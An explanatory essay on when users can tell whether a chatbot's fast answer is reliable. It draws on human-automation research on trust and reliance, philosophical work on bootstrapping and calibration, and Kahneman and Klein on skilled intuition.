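# When users can tell that an AI model's fast answer is reliable, and how calibrated reliance is measured

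## What does it mean to rely well on a fast answer?

Large language models learn patterns from large amounts of text and can write answers to questions in ordinary language. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT alone had 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), an announcement by its maker, OpenAI. A chatbot usually answers within seconds, in fluent prose that reads much the same when the answer is wrong. Its value therefore depends partly on whether users can tell which answers to accept. Users who can't tell must either live with the errors or check everything and lose the time saved. Researchers use the terms appropriate reliance and calibrated reliance for the goal of relying on a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. They were studying it in cockpits, on ships and in factories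 long before chatbots existed.

### Three things called "fast"

A fast answer is one that a model gives with little or no reasoning beforehand. Many current models can work through intermediate steps, such as a calculation or a comparison of possible answers, before they produce the text that the user reads. A reasoning mode is a setting in which they do this.

Latency, the time a user waits, depends on the hardware, the load on the service and the length of the reply, as well as on how much the model reasons. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes an option that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, with no change in capability. A reply in that mode can appear quickly even after long reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that a ChatGPT response may begin while the model is still reasoning, with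 more detail to follow. Experiments can test whether users still learn anything from a wait.

Readers also differ in how quickly they accept an answer. One person pastes a reply into an email after a glance, while another spends ten minutes checking the same reply. A reader can hurriedly accept an answer that took the model minutes of reasoning, or carefully check one that came instantly. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in what people did, including how they copied, pasted and scrolled, while they planned trips, solved quizzes and summarised articles with a model's help.

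Chatbots differ in how much control they give users over reasoning. Paying ChatGPT users have a slider that runs from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High. Not every plan includes every level, and some plans add a Pro option for the hardest tasks. Free users have a Think button. Since August 2026, a single model has produced both the Instant answers and those that use more reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI wanted both kinds of answer to share a tone and style, which probably makes it harder to tell from the wording how much reasoning went into a reply.

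Users of the Claude app choose an effort level, but Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* states that they cannot turn off "thinking", the company's word for reasoning, on the newest models. Even so, the model determines for each request whether to reason and how much, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. It may answer a simple factual question without reasoning, and no effort level guarantees that it will reason. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* lists low, medium and high effort levels for Gemini. Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reported that people on the free plan could no longer choose a model manually.

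The label on the screen can therefore mislead, and a ChatGPT user who picks Instant cannot always know whether the reply was a fast answer in the first sense. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while Instant stays selected. On the plans for large organisations and universities, Instant generally no longer does this, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. OpenAI cautioned that with the older GPT-5.5, Instant could pass a question to the reasoning mode without showing any trace of it when the reasoning was brief. Claude's app, by contrast, shows a timer and a summary of the reasoning.

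### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour, namely whether a person adopts the answer. The standard source for this distinction is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in the journal *Human Factors*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In *Behavioral Indicators*, for example, participants rated statements such as "I can trust the system" from 1 to 7 after each task.

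Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They describe trust as part of a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Other factors can interfere at the later steps, including workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. An operator who trusts a machine may still have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

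People can also rely on a tool they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students thought human experts more dependable than AI systems but consulted the experts less, because asking a person was socially uncomfortable in a way that asking a chatbot was not. One student knew that AI makes mistakes, liked being able to ask in private, and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". These are students' accounts of their own habits, so they cannot show how common the pattern is in the wider public.

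Trust and use tend to be correlated across a population. In a survey of the British public, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that use of language models was the strongest predictor of trust in the information they give, and that regular users were more trusting on every topic. The correlation doesn't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. It also reveals little about how people treat single answers, since a person can use a chatbot daily and discard half of what it writes. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the experimental literature in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that measurements of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. They argued for measuring behaviour separately.

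Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's complacency towards automation and then had them monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but they say this possibility needs more study.

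### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting answers that are wrong, or following a system more often than the evidence warrants. For example, someone asks a chatbot when the last train leaves, trusts its answer of 23:40, and misses the train because the timetable changed a month ago and it now leaves at 23:10. Underreliance means rejecting answers that are right, or following the system less often than the evidence warrants. For example, a cook asks a chatbot to cut a recipe from six portions to four, and it correctly reduces the flour from 300 grams to 200. The cook doesn't believe a chatbot can do arithmetic, guesses 225 grams instead, and bakes a dry cake.

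Each definition has two parts, which can lead to different judgments of the same decision. Suppose a traveller follows a wrong train time from a tool that is right 99 times in 100, and nothing about the reply looked odd. The decision was sensible given how often the traveller should follow such a tool, but it counts as overreliance when judged by the single answer. Most experiments count single answers because the experimenter knows which ones were wrong. This gives clean data, but the count includes some errors that no reasonable user could have caught.

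### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. A person who feels 80% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about 80 of them are right. People can show their confidence by stating it or by how often they act on what they read. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, case by case, and a user can be well calibrated without it.

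Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user knows the model's overall accuracy but can't tell which answers are right, so they accept 80 at random. On average, 64 of the accepted answers will be right and 16 wrong, and 16 of the 20 rejected answers will also be right. The user's acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but the answers they accept are no more likely to be right than the ones they reject, since 80% of each group is right. The table compares this user with three others who face the same 100 answers.

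| How the user chooses | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 at random (average result) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts answers on one subject only | 49 | 1 | 31 | 19 |
| Accepts exactly the right answers | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Accepting answers at random, at a rate that matches the model's accuracy, is a poor policy unless the user is more accurate than the model on the questions they reject. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a user who accepts everything ends up with 80 right answers. A user who accepts 80 answers at random gets 64 right on average, and would need to answer more than 16 of the other 20 questions correctly on their own to do better.

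Raees and Papangelis argue that accepting everything from an accurate system is not appropriate reliance, because the user is complying without telling good advice from bad. This is correct as a description of skill but less convincing as advice, because a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and has no better source, will get more right by accepting everything than by any other policy. Accepting everything is harder to justify when a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one, as with the dose of a medicine.

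The third row shows a user who checks some answers and accepts the rest. Suppose that half the questions are about general knowledge, where the model gets 49 of 50 right, and half are about local services, where it gets 31 of 50 right. A user who has noticed the difference accepts the general knowledge answers and checks the others. They cannot tell whether any single answer is right, but by checking 50 answers they cut the errors they accept from 20 to one.

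Lee and See had terms for this kind of partial skill. Trust has good *resolution* when it rises and falls with the system's capability, and poor resolution when large changes in capability barely affect it. It has *functional specificity* when a person trusts the system's functions to different degrees, and *temporal specificity* when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's performance. Discrimination applies the same idea to individual answers.

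### From autopilots to chatbots

Lee and See were writing about autopilots, navigation systems and industrial controllers. Their review opens with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. But in paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See called these two kinds of failure *misuse* and *disuse*, terms that Parasuraman and Riley had set out in 1997 and that correspond closely to overreliance and underreliance.

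Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would have taken from a person. The findings on aversion are mixed, and in some experiments people prefer the algorithm. Both terms describe a general leaning towards or away from machines, not whether a person followed the machine in the right cases.

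Chatbots have made all of this harder to observe. An autopilot's heading is right or wrong, but a request for a travel plan or a cover letter has no single recommendation for the user to accept or reject, and often no correct answer to score it against. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that a reply can be fluent and factually accurate and still have gaps in its logic. For open-ended requests, it proposes looking at outcomes, such as whether people reached their goals. Records of real conversations help only in part because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users type next but mostly not what users believe or do afterwards.

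Fluent writing can make a chatbot's answer seem reliable, a problem that navigation systems don't pose because they don't support their directions with prose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". But the same paper also cites evidence that some users hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when these are far more accurate than people's own.

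A chatbot also has no fixed error rate for users to learn. The rate varies with the subject and the amount of reasoning, and it changes when the company replaces the model. In OpenAI's internal tests on financial, medical and legal questions, the share of replies containing a factual mistake was about 62% lower with GPT‑5.6 Luna than with GPT‑5.5 Instant. Luna became the default for free users in August 2026, so anyone whose caution was based on experience with the older model became too cautious on such questions. The model can also change mid-conversation, because ChatGPT may switch to another one when a subscriber reaches a usage limit. The random user in the example above knew that the model was right 80% of the time, but people who ask a chatbot a question seldom have such a figure.

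## Must you know when a source is reliable before you can learn from it?

Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, have long disagreed about whether people can learn from a source before they know that it is reliable. Most of their examples concern eyesight, fuel gauges and telescopes. These carry over fairly well to chatbots, because someone reading a chatbot's answer, like a driver reading a fuel gauge, usually can't directly observe what it reports.

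Three possible requirements for learning from a source are easy to confuse. The first is that the source is reliable, meaning that it is right most of the time, whether or not anyone knows this. The second is that the person knows the source is reliable overall. The third is that the person knows *when* it is reliable, that is, whether it is likely to be right about this question on this occasion.

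### Overall reliability and reliability on one occasion

Suppose a car's fuel gauge is accurate on level roads but reads half a tank too high on steep hills. The owner knows from a year of records that the gauge is right nine times in ten, but has never noticed that the errors happen on hills. The owner therefore trusts the gauge as much as ever on a mountain road with a nearly empty tank, and runs out of petrol. The user in the earlier example who accepted 80 of 100 answers at random had the same problem.

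People can also know when a source that is unreliable overall is reliable. A driver who knows that a gauge works only while the engine is cold can learn from it every morning, even though it is wrong for most of the day. Cohen (2010) allows for this in a note on eyesight in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. He writes that people need justification for thinking that their perception is reliable on the occasion when they form a belief, which is compatible with their perception being unreliable in general.

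Jackson (2018), in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, describes someone who knows that his colour vision is reliable but still reasons badly about a single observation. Jonny sees a red table at an open-air market in good natural light. It occurs to him that the table might be white with red lights shining on it, and he dismisses the idea on the ground that the table is red. The daylight would have been a good reason to dismiss it, but he didn't appeal to that. Jackson calls Jonny's reasoning "repugnant". Jonny's general confidence in his eyes does not entitle him to rule out a particular fault by citing an observation that the fault would have made unreliable.

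Conservatism, as Jackson calls it, is the view that a person must have grounds for ruling out an error that do not depend on the observation in question. He argues that this view explains what is wrong with Jonny's reasoning better than a demand for knowledge of overall reliability does, since Jonny meets that demand. He also suggests a way of resisting conservatism. As he defines it, the requirement applies only to possible errors a person has considered, so nobody has to rule out every outlandish possibility before believing their eyes. A chatbot user could reasonably accept that standard. Someone who has begun to wonder whether a train time is out of date can't find out by rereading it.

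### The KR principle

Stewart Cohen's KR principle (2002) is the usual form of the demand for knowledge of overall reliability. It holds that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable. Cohen used the term *basic knowledge* for knowledge that people get from a source before they know it is reliable. Many epistemologists accept basic knowledge and so reject KR. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride 2017) lists William Alston, Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick and Ernest Sosa among them. One attraction of their position is that small children seem to learn a great deal by looking around, long before they have any opinion about how reliable their eyes are.

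Cohen's worry was that basic knowledge makes some further knowledge too easy to get. In McBride's example, Danny tells me that he has a red table in his office. Suppose I now know that he has one. It follows that he did not mislead me by saying so when he had none, so I seem able to know that too. The inference is valid, but nobody would accept it as a way of checking whether Danny told the truth. McBride also points out that rejecting KR does not by itself mean that I know about Danny's table. If KR is false, some sources can provide knowledge before we know they are reliable, but Danny may not be one of them.

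Cohen's wording of KR doesn't require a person to know that a source is reliable before learning from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes the loophole this leaves. Coherentists think that beliefs are justified together, by fitting into a consistent whole. On that view, a person can come to know what a source reports and that the source is reliable at the same moment, which satisfies KR. But the person may have gone through the same steps as before, taking the source's word and then inferring from it that the source is reliable. Closing the loophole requires a stronger version of KR, in which knowledge that the source is reliable must come first and must not depend on anything the source supplied.

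### Track records and Roxanne's petrol gauge

Alston asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious method is to check its track record, which means taking a sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, listening or touching and using the proportion that were true as an estimate of reliability. A typical premise is that on Tuesday morning Anna formed the perceptual belief that it was raining, and it was raining. But to find out whether it was raining, the investigator has to look out of the window or rely on someone else who did. All the premises therefore rest on perception, the source being tested.

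Alston called the argument *epistemically* circular, because anyone who claims to be justified in accepting its premises is already assuming that perception works. It is not logically circular, since the conclusion is not among the premises. Thomas Reid had made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he said that you can't find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because an honest man and a liar would give the same answer.

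Jonathan Vogel's case of Roxanne, from 2000, moves the problem from eyesight to an instrument. Roxanne's car has a highly reliable petrol gauge. She believes whatever it reads, but she has no information about whether it is reliable. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, lays out her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Roxanne looks at the gauge and comes to believe that the tank is full.
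2. She also notices that the gauge reads "F".
3. She puts the two beliefs together: the gauge reads "F" and the tank is full.
4. She infers that the gauge was accurate this time.
5. She does the same on many other days, with many other readings.
6. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne never checks the gauge against a dipstick or the pump. Vogel called her procedure bootstrapping and thought it obvious that nobody can learn this way whether a gauge works. But her belief about the fuel comes from a reliable gauge, her eyesight is good, and generalising from many cases is normally a good way to reason. If knowledge requires only reliability, it is hard to say where she went wrong.

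Cohen explains the failure with a test of colour vision. Someone holds up coloured cards across a room. I see that the first looks red, conclude that it is red, and count one success for my eyes. I can predict before the test starts that every card will count as a success, because I will judge each card's actual colour by how it looks to me. Since the result is guaranteed, the test can't confirm that my colour vision is reliable.

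He adds that the test can reveal only some faults. If the colours seemed to change while I looked, I would have reason to doubt my eyes, so the fact that they don't is a little evidence in favour of my eyes. But the test would not expose a systematic fault. If red things always looked green to me, the cards would still seem perfectly stable. Similarly, if a user asks a chatbot the same question five times and the answers vary, something is wrong, but a consistently mistaken model would also give five identical answers.

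Checking one instrument against another is a limited test. Melchior imagines a tenant who suspects that the landlord has tampered with a thermometer and checks it against a second one. Agreement between them can support the first thermometer if the tenant has reason to trust the second. It can't show that both are accurate, because the landlord may have tampered with both in the same way. A user who checks one chatbot against another has the same problem whenever the two could share an error, as they might if they learned from much of the same text.

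Cohen also discusses Jonathan Weisberg's example of Starla, a newspaper reader who already knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, accepts it, and becomes very slightly more confident that the next sentence will be true. Weisberg and Cohen agree that even this small increase is unjustified. She already knew that the first sentence would probably be true, whatever it was, and she learned only its content by reading it. Readers of a long chatbot reply can make the same mistake. By the fifth paragraph, they may feel that the first four have shown the reply to be reliable, although they have checked none of it.

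More philosophers agree that bootstrapping is bad reasoning than agree on which step is faulty. Vogel proposed a ban on using a rule of reasoning to establish its own reliability. Cohen objected with a case in which an oracle tells him that if his colour vision ever works a certain number of times in a row, then it is reliable. If he is justified in believing that it has worked that many times in a row, he should be able to conclude by simple logic that it is reliable, but the ban would forbid this. Cohen thinks this shows that the mistake comes earlier, when he concludes that his colour vision worked based only on what it showed him.

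### The problem of the criterion

The stronger form of KR would stop Roxanne, but it threatens to stop everyone else as well. Ancient sceptics saw the difficulty and used it to argue that people should suspend judgment. In its modern version it has two assumptions:

1. We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

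Roxanne could satisfy the second assumption by checking the level in her tank with a stick. But then she relies on her eyes, and by the first assumption she must already know that they are reliable. To learn that, she must know that some of what she has seen was true, which requires a third source, such as touch or the word of a friend. Since the number of sources is finite, she must eventually return to one she has already used. On these assumptions, nobody knows anything. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion.

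Each proposed solution has a drawback. Reid held that people know directly, by common sense, that their faculties are reliable, but then they have to trust common sense. Crispin Wright argued that everyone is entitled to take certain things for granted, because inquiry could not begin otherwise. Critics reply that this shows only that the assumption is practical, not that it is true. Melchior concludes that we have three options, all unattractive: accept that people can gain knowledge of reliability as easily as Roxanne did, accept scepticism, or deny that people always know what they can see follows from things they know.

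Chatbot users can mostly avoid this regress. It is serious for perception, memory and reasoning because people have nothing more fundamental to check them with. But users can check a chatbot, like a gauge, against sources they trusted before chatbots existed, such as their eyes, timetables, calculators and friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition makes the same distinction. It says that a demand for independent evidence of reliability leads to a regress if it covers every source, but has "substantial plausibility" for scientific instruments and other derived sources. One can therefore hold chatbots to the stronger form of KR without becoming a sceptic about everything.

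### Why many philosophers reject the demand

According to the simplest version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. On this view, Roxanne knows how much petrol she has, and someone who takes a correct answer from a reliable chatbot knows the answer, even if they have never thought about how often the chatbot is right. This fits the way people talk, since most of us would say that a child who looks up the capital of Mongolia in a good atlas now knows it.

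Alston, who accepted a form of reliabilism, concluded that a track-record argument for perception can succeed. If perception is reliable, the argument's premises are justified, and so is its conclusion. But he recognized that this gives little help to someone who wants to know which sources to trust, and compared it to offering "a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer can equally well claim that *if* the ball is reliable, its record will show it. Reliabilism can explain how a user comes to know something from a good source, but it doesn't help a user choose between two answers.

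Ernest Sosa tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is true belief from a reliable process. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a coherent view of one's sources and why they are reliable. Only reflective knowledge requires meeting KR. Cohen and James Van Cleve both objected that Roxanne can still use the gauge to gain reflective knowledge. She collects animal knowledge from the gauge, infers from it that the gauge is reliable, and so gains the coherent view that turns her animal knowledge into reflective knowledge. The distinction is still useful for describing the difference between a user who happens to have a good tool and one who also understands where it fails, provided that this understanding came from somewhere other than the tool.

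Cohen later gave a different answer, on which people have some justification for trusting their eyes before they look at anything. In 2002 he had tried to defend the view that the two kinds of justification arrive together, but by 2010 he thought the attempt had failed. His new argument uses a rule that many of his opponents accept, which is that if something looks red, you may believe it is red unless you have a reason for doubt. Before looking at a card, I suppose that it looks red and use the rule to infer that it is red. I then drop the supposition and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. Since I can do the same for every other colour, I have some reason, before I see any card, to think that the cards' colours match how they look. When I do look, I learn the cards' colours but nothing about my eyes. Cohen writes that this is why bootstrapping feels like "spinning one's wheels".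 He concedes that getting a factual conclusion from pure reasoning seems a little like a conjuring trick.

Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, thinks that Cohen's method fails. My experience of a card looking red justifies me in believing that it is red. If I only suppose that it looks red, I don't have that experience, so I can't infer that the card is red unless I already know that looks are a good guide to colour. Van Cleve draws a comparison with Descartes, who held that an atheist can be certain of a theorem while clearly grasping the proof, but loses that certainty afterwards because he has no guarantee that clear grasping leads to truth. If Cohen's method worked, the atheist could get that guarantee just by supposing that he clearly grasps something and inferring that it is true.

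Van Cleve also accuses Cohen of inconsistency for saying that a red appearance is enough to justify the belief while requiring justification for trusting one's eyes as well. Cohen can answer this because he thinks anyone able to use the rule automatically has that further justification. The objection about supposing is harder to answer.

Even if Cohen is right about eyesight, chatbot users cannot take the same approach. He regards the rule about colours as a necessary truth about rationality, but no such truth connects a chatbot's statements with the facts. A reasonable person who had never heard of chatbots would have no view about how often they are right.

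Martin Davies offers a distinction that is easier to apply. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) describes it as one between deciding what to believe and settling a question. Someone deciding what to believe may start from their existing beliefs and see what follows. Settling a question means treating it as open, which rules out evidence that is good only if the answer is yes. A person who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol and has no doubts about the reply may reasonably use it. Once they ask whether the reply is correct, they are settling a question and need something besides the reply. The same is true when they have a specific reason for doubt, just as people who learn that their colour vision is faulty can't restore their confidence in it by looking at more colours.

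### Cummins on calibrating intuitions

A separate argument began with philosophers' intuitions, the immediate judgments they often use to test a theory against imaginary cases. In a well-known type of case, named after Edmund Gettier, a person has a good reason for a belief that is true only by luck, and most readers judge at once that the person did not know it. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, compared this practice with science, where researchers adjust theories and observations to each other until they fit. He thought that philosophers had copied the procedure but left out the check on instruments that helps make it trustworthy in science.

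Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out the argument in detail. Calibrating an instrument, in Cummins's sense, means comparing its readings with known values to find out how it distorts them. This differs from the calibration of confidence described earlier, although both compare a reading with the truth. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had created them. Cummins wrote that the right response was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and distance.

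To calibrate intuitions in the same way, philosophers would need a set of correct answers about knowledge, justice or free will. Cummins put four conditions on these answers. They must concern the same subject as the intuitions. They must not come from intuition, or from any other source that still needs calibrating, such as the untested intuitions of experts. And they must not be limited to cases on which everyone already agrees, since testing people on those would be pointless. He thought only a fully developed theory of the subject could meet all four conditions, so intuition could not be calibrated without one. But philosophers who had such a theory could answer their questions from it and would no longer need intuition. Cummins therefore concluded that intuition is "epistemologically useless".

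If the argument were sound for every source, chatbot users could check an answer only by finding it out some other way, and then they would not have needed the chatbot.

The standard reply is that calibration need not cover everything. People can check an instrument where they have another way of finding the answer, then use it where they have none. Galileo's telescope could be checked on towers on earth and then pointed at the moon. Irikefe adds that this example breaks one of Cummins's own conditions, because people knew the towers' size and distance through eyesight and measurement, which need calibrating too. An ordinary eye test also breaks it, because the optician judges the patient's answers using eyes that someone else must have tested. Nobody concludes that eye tests are worthless, so the condition is too strict.

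The reply has a gap, which Galileo's critics noticed. Irikefe quotes Edouard Machery's observation that a telescope tested on towers had not been tested on lunar craters or the moons of Jupiter. One opponent, Martin Horky, dismissed what Galileo had seen on the grounds that the heavens might be different from the earth. Testing the telescope on more towers would not have answered Horky, because Galileo's side needed a reason to think that it worked the same way on distant lights in the sky as on objects on the ground.

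Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012) turned this into a general account in *Intuition & Calibration*. What they call extrapolative calibration requires a *partial certified basis*, which is a limited set of cases on which the instrument has passed a proper test, and a *theory of the instrument*, which is an understanding of how it works that explains why its success should continue on other cases. The theory may be rough, but without it a good score on the tested cases is no evidence about the rest. *Intuition & Calibration* finds no good way to calibrate philosophical intuitions at present, though it leaves open that one may be found. Everyday judgments, such as seeing that a friend is being cruel, are reliable enough to serve as a basis, but Weinberg and colleagues knew of no theory that would justify extending that reliability to the strange cases philosophers invent.

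Irikefe believes that such a theory exists. Philosophers judge imaginary cases with the same abilities that everyone uses to tell whether a neighbour knows something or is only guessing. If those abilities work in daily life, they should also work on imaginary cases that could easily happen. Irikefe excludes cases that would require different laws of nature, such as people who split in two. In one case that could easily happen, a man telephones a hospital and hears that a patient with his wife's name is there. His wife is in hospital, but a different one. Machery and colleagues put this case to people in 23 countries and 17 languages. Roughly 70% to 90% gave the standard answer, that the man did not know his wife was in hospital because his belief was true only by luck.

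These results answer the worry that intuitions vary with culture better than they answer Cummins. Wide agreement shows that a judgment is stable, but people can agree on a mistake. The deeper problem is that we have no other source to check these intuitions against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can use their senses to find out whether an imaginary person has knowledge. Chatbots are much easier to check, because many of their answers concern matters that people can look up, measure or try out.

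Avner Baz has argued that consequences give everyday judgments a kind of calibration, since people who are wrong about the world sooner or later face the results. Irikefe replies with a survey that asked almost 700 American adults which of two photographs showed more people, one of the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration and one of the crowd at Barack Obama's. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the half-empty picture, compared with 3% of people who had not voted. The survey shows that people can ignore plain evidence when they have a stake in the answer, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing from consequences. A more common problem for chatbot users is that they face no consequences when an answer is wrong. Someone who asks about the causes of a medieval war may never discover the mistake, as a cook would with a bad recipe.

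### How a novice can choose between experts

Alvin Goldman took up a more practical version of the problem in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* Two people who claim expertise disagree, and a novice has to decide which to believe. The novice lacks the expertise to judge the matter directly. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might still help: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, assessments such as degrees and professional credentials, signs of bias or financial interest, and track records.

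How well experts argue is an unreliable guide to which of them to trust. A novice who can't follow the evidence may still notice that one expert answers every objection quickly and smoothly while the other struggles. Goldman allowed that this could indicate mastery of the subject, but warned that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. Fluency is an even weaker sign with a chatbot, because its prose is fluent whether the answer is right or wrong.

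The number of people who agree with a claim can mislead in a similar way. If a hundred followers repeat whatever their guru teaches, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that this expert would have noticed and objected if the claim were false.

Goldman was most hopeful about track records, because anyone can later check some of the claims that only an expert can make. A novice doesn't know how to calculate the date of an eclipse, but can go outside on the day and look. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust on questions the novice can't check. The novice avoids Roxanne's mistake because the evidence comes from watching the sky rather than from the astronomer's own word.

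### What this means for a chatbot user

A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" and accepts a "yes" as confirmation is doing roughly what Roxanne did, or what Reid's questioner did with the man who might be a liar. If the model is wrong about the answer, it may well be wrong about whether the answer is right. The reply can still be useful when it contains something to check, such as a calculation or the name of a document, but then the support comes from the checking, not from the model's assurance.

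Independent evidence about the assurances would change this. Suppose researchers asked a model thousands of questions with known answers and found that it was right 95% of the time when it expressed confidence and 60% when it expressed doubt. A user who knew this could learn something from the model's "yes", just as Roxanne could have learned from her gauge if a mechanic had tested it. Experiments would have to show whether models' reports of confidence do track the truth. The user's reason for believing the reports must come from such experiments, not from the model's own description of how careful it is.

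Many people test a chatbot by asking it about things they know well. A nurse asks about wound care, a chess player about openings, and each marks the replies. This is calibration by overlap, and it differs from bootstrapping because the chatbot can fail the test. That holds only if the nurse marks the replies from her own knowledge. If a reply surprises her and the model's explanation convinces her that it must be right, she is using Roxanne's method.

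People also tend to overestimate what a short test proves. A model that is right 86% of the time on a subject has about a 5% chance of answering all 20 questions on a test correctly, if its errors are independent. A perfect score on 20 questions could therefore come from a model that is wrong about one time in seven, and a perfect score on five questions is much weaker evidence of reliability.

Suppose the nurse runs a long test and finds the model right 95% of the time on wound care, then asks it about tenancy law. To expect the same accuracy, she has to assume that whatever made the model right about wound care works about as well on tenancy law. Weinberg and colleagues called this part of extrapolative calibration a theory of the instrument. Her test doesn't support that assumption, which could easily be false. Much more may have been written about one subject than the other, the law may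 differ between regions or have changed last year, and a nurse probably asks clearer questions about nursing. If the model happens to be weak in her specialty, the errors she catches there might also make her too suspicious of it elsewhere.

She can make the assumption safer by testing the model on questions close to the ones she wants to ask. A test on one area of tenancy law, with answers from an official guide, supports trust in neighbouring areas better than any number of questions about wounds. Like Goldman's novice with eclipses, she can also keep a record of answers she can check later, such as opening hours, software instructions and advice on filling in a form.

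She can learn from such records which subjects and kinds of question the model handles well, which is part of knowing *when* it is reliable. But if the model is right 95% of the time within a subject, the records don't show her which one answer in twenty is wrong. To identify it, she needs a sign that differs between right and wrong answers, and a reason to trust that sign that is independent of the answers themselves.

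## When can people tell that a quick judgement is right?

A quick judgement can feel right and still be wrong. Psychologists have spent decades studying when such judgements are accurate and whether the people who make them can tell. Their findings are relevant to chatbots because users often judge quickly whether to accept a reply. Learning when to trust a model may also require much the same conditions as learning when to trust a hunch.

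### What skilled intuition needs

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explored their differences over expert intuition and found that they agreed on most of the important questions. Klein had studied professionals who made good decisions very quickly, while Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which quick judgements went wrong.

Klein's work began with fire crew commanders. They usually thought of only one plan, although he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and looked for another only if they couldn't fix it. Other researchers found that nurses caring for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first the nurses couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the signs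 they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

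Both men accept Herbert Simon's explanation of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory. An intuition can therefore be skilled only if the environment contains valid cues and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, so an experienced commander has something to recognise. A share trader has much less to recognise, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

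Confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is unreliable, so several weak reports that repeat one another can leave them strongly convinced. Kahneman and Klein advise judging any intuition, including one's own, by asking how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn its patterns.

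Kahneman and Klein also found that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Klein pointed out that good experts often notice when a case is unusual, as when a doctor realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness. But recognising that one's own hunch is faulty is a different ability, and they think that people, including experts, are not good at it.

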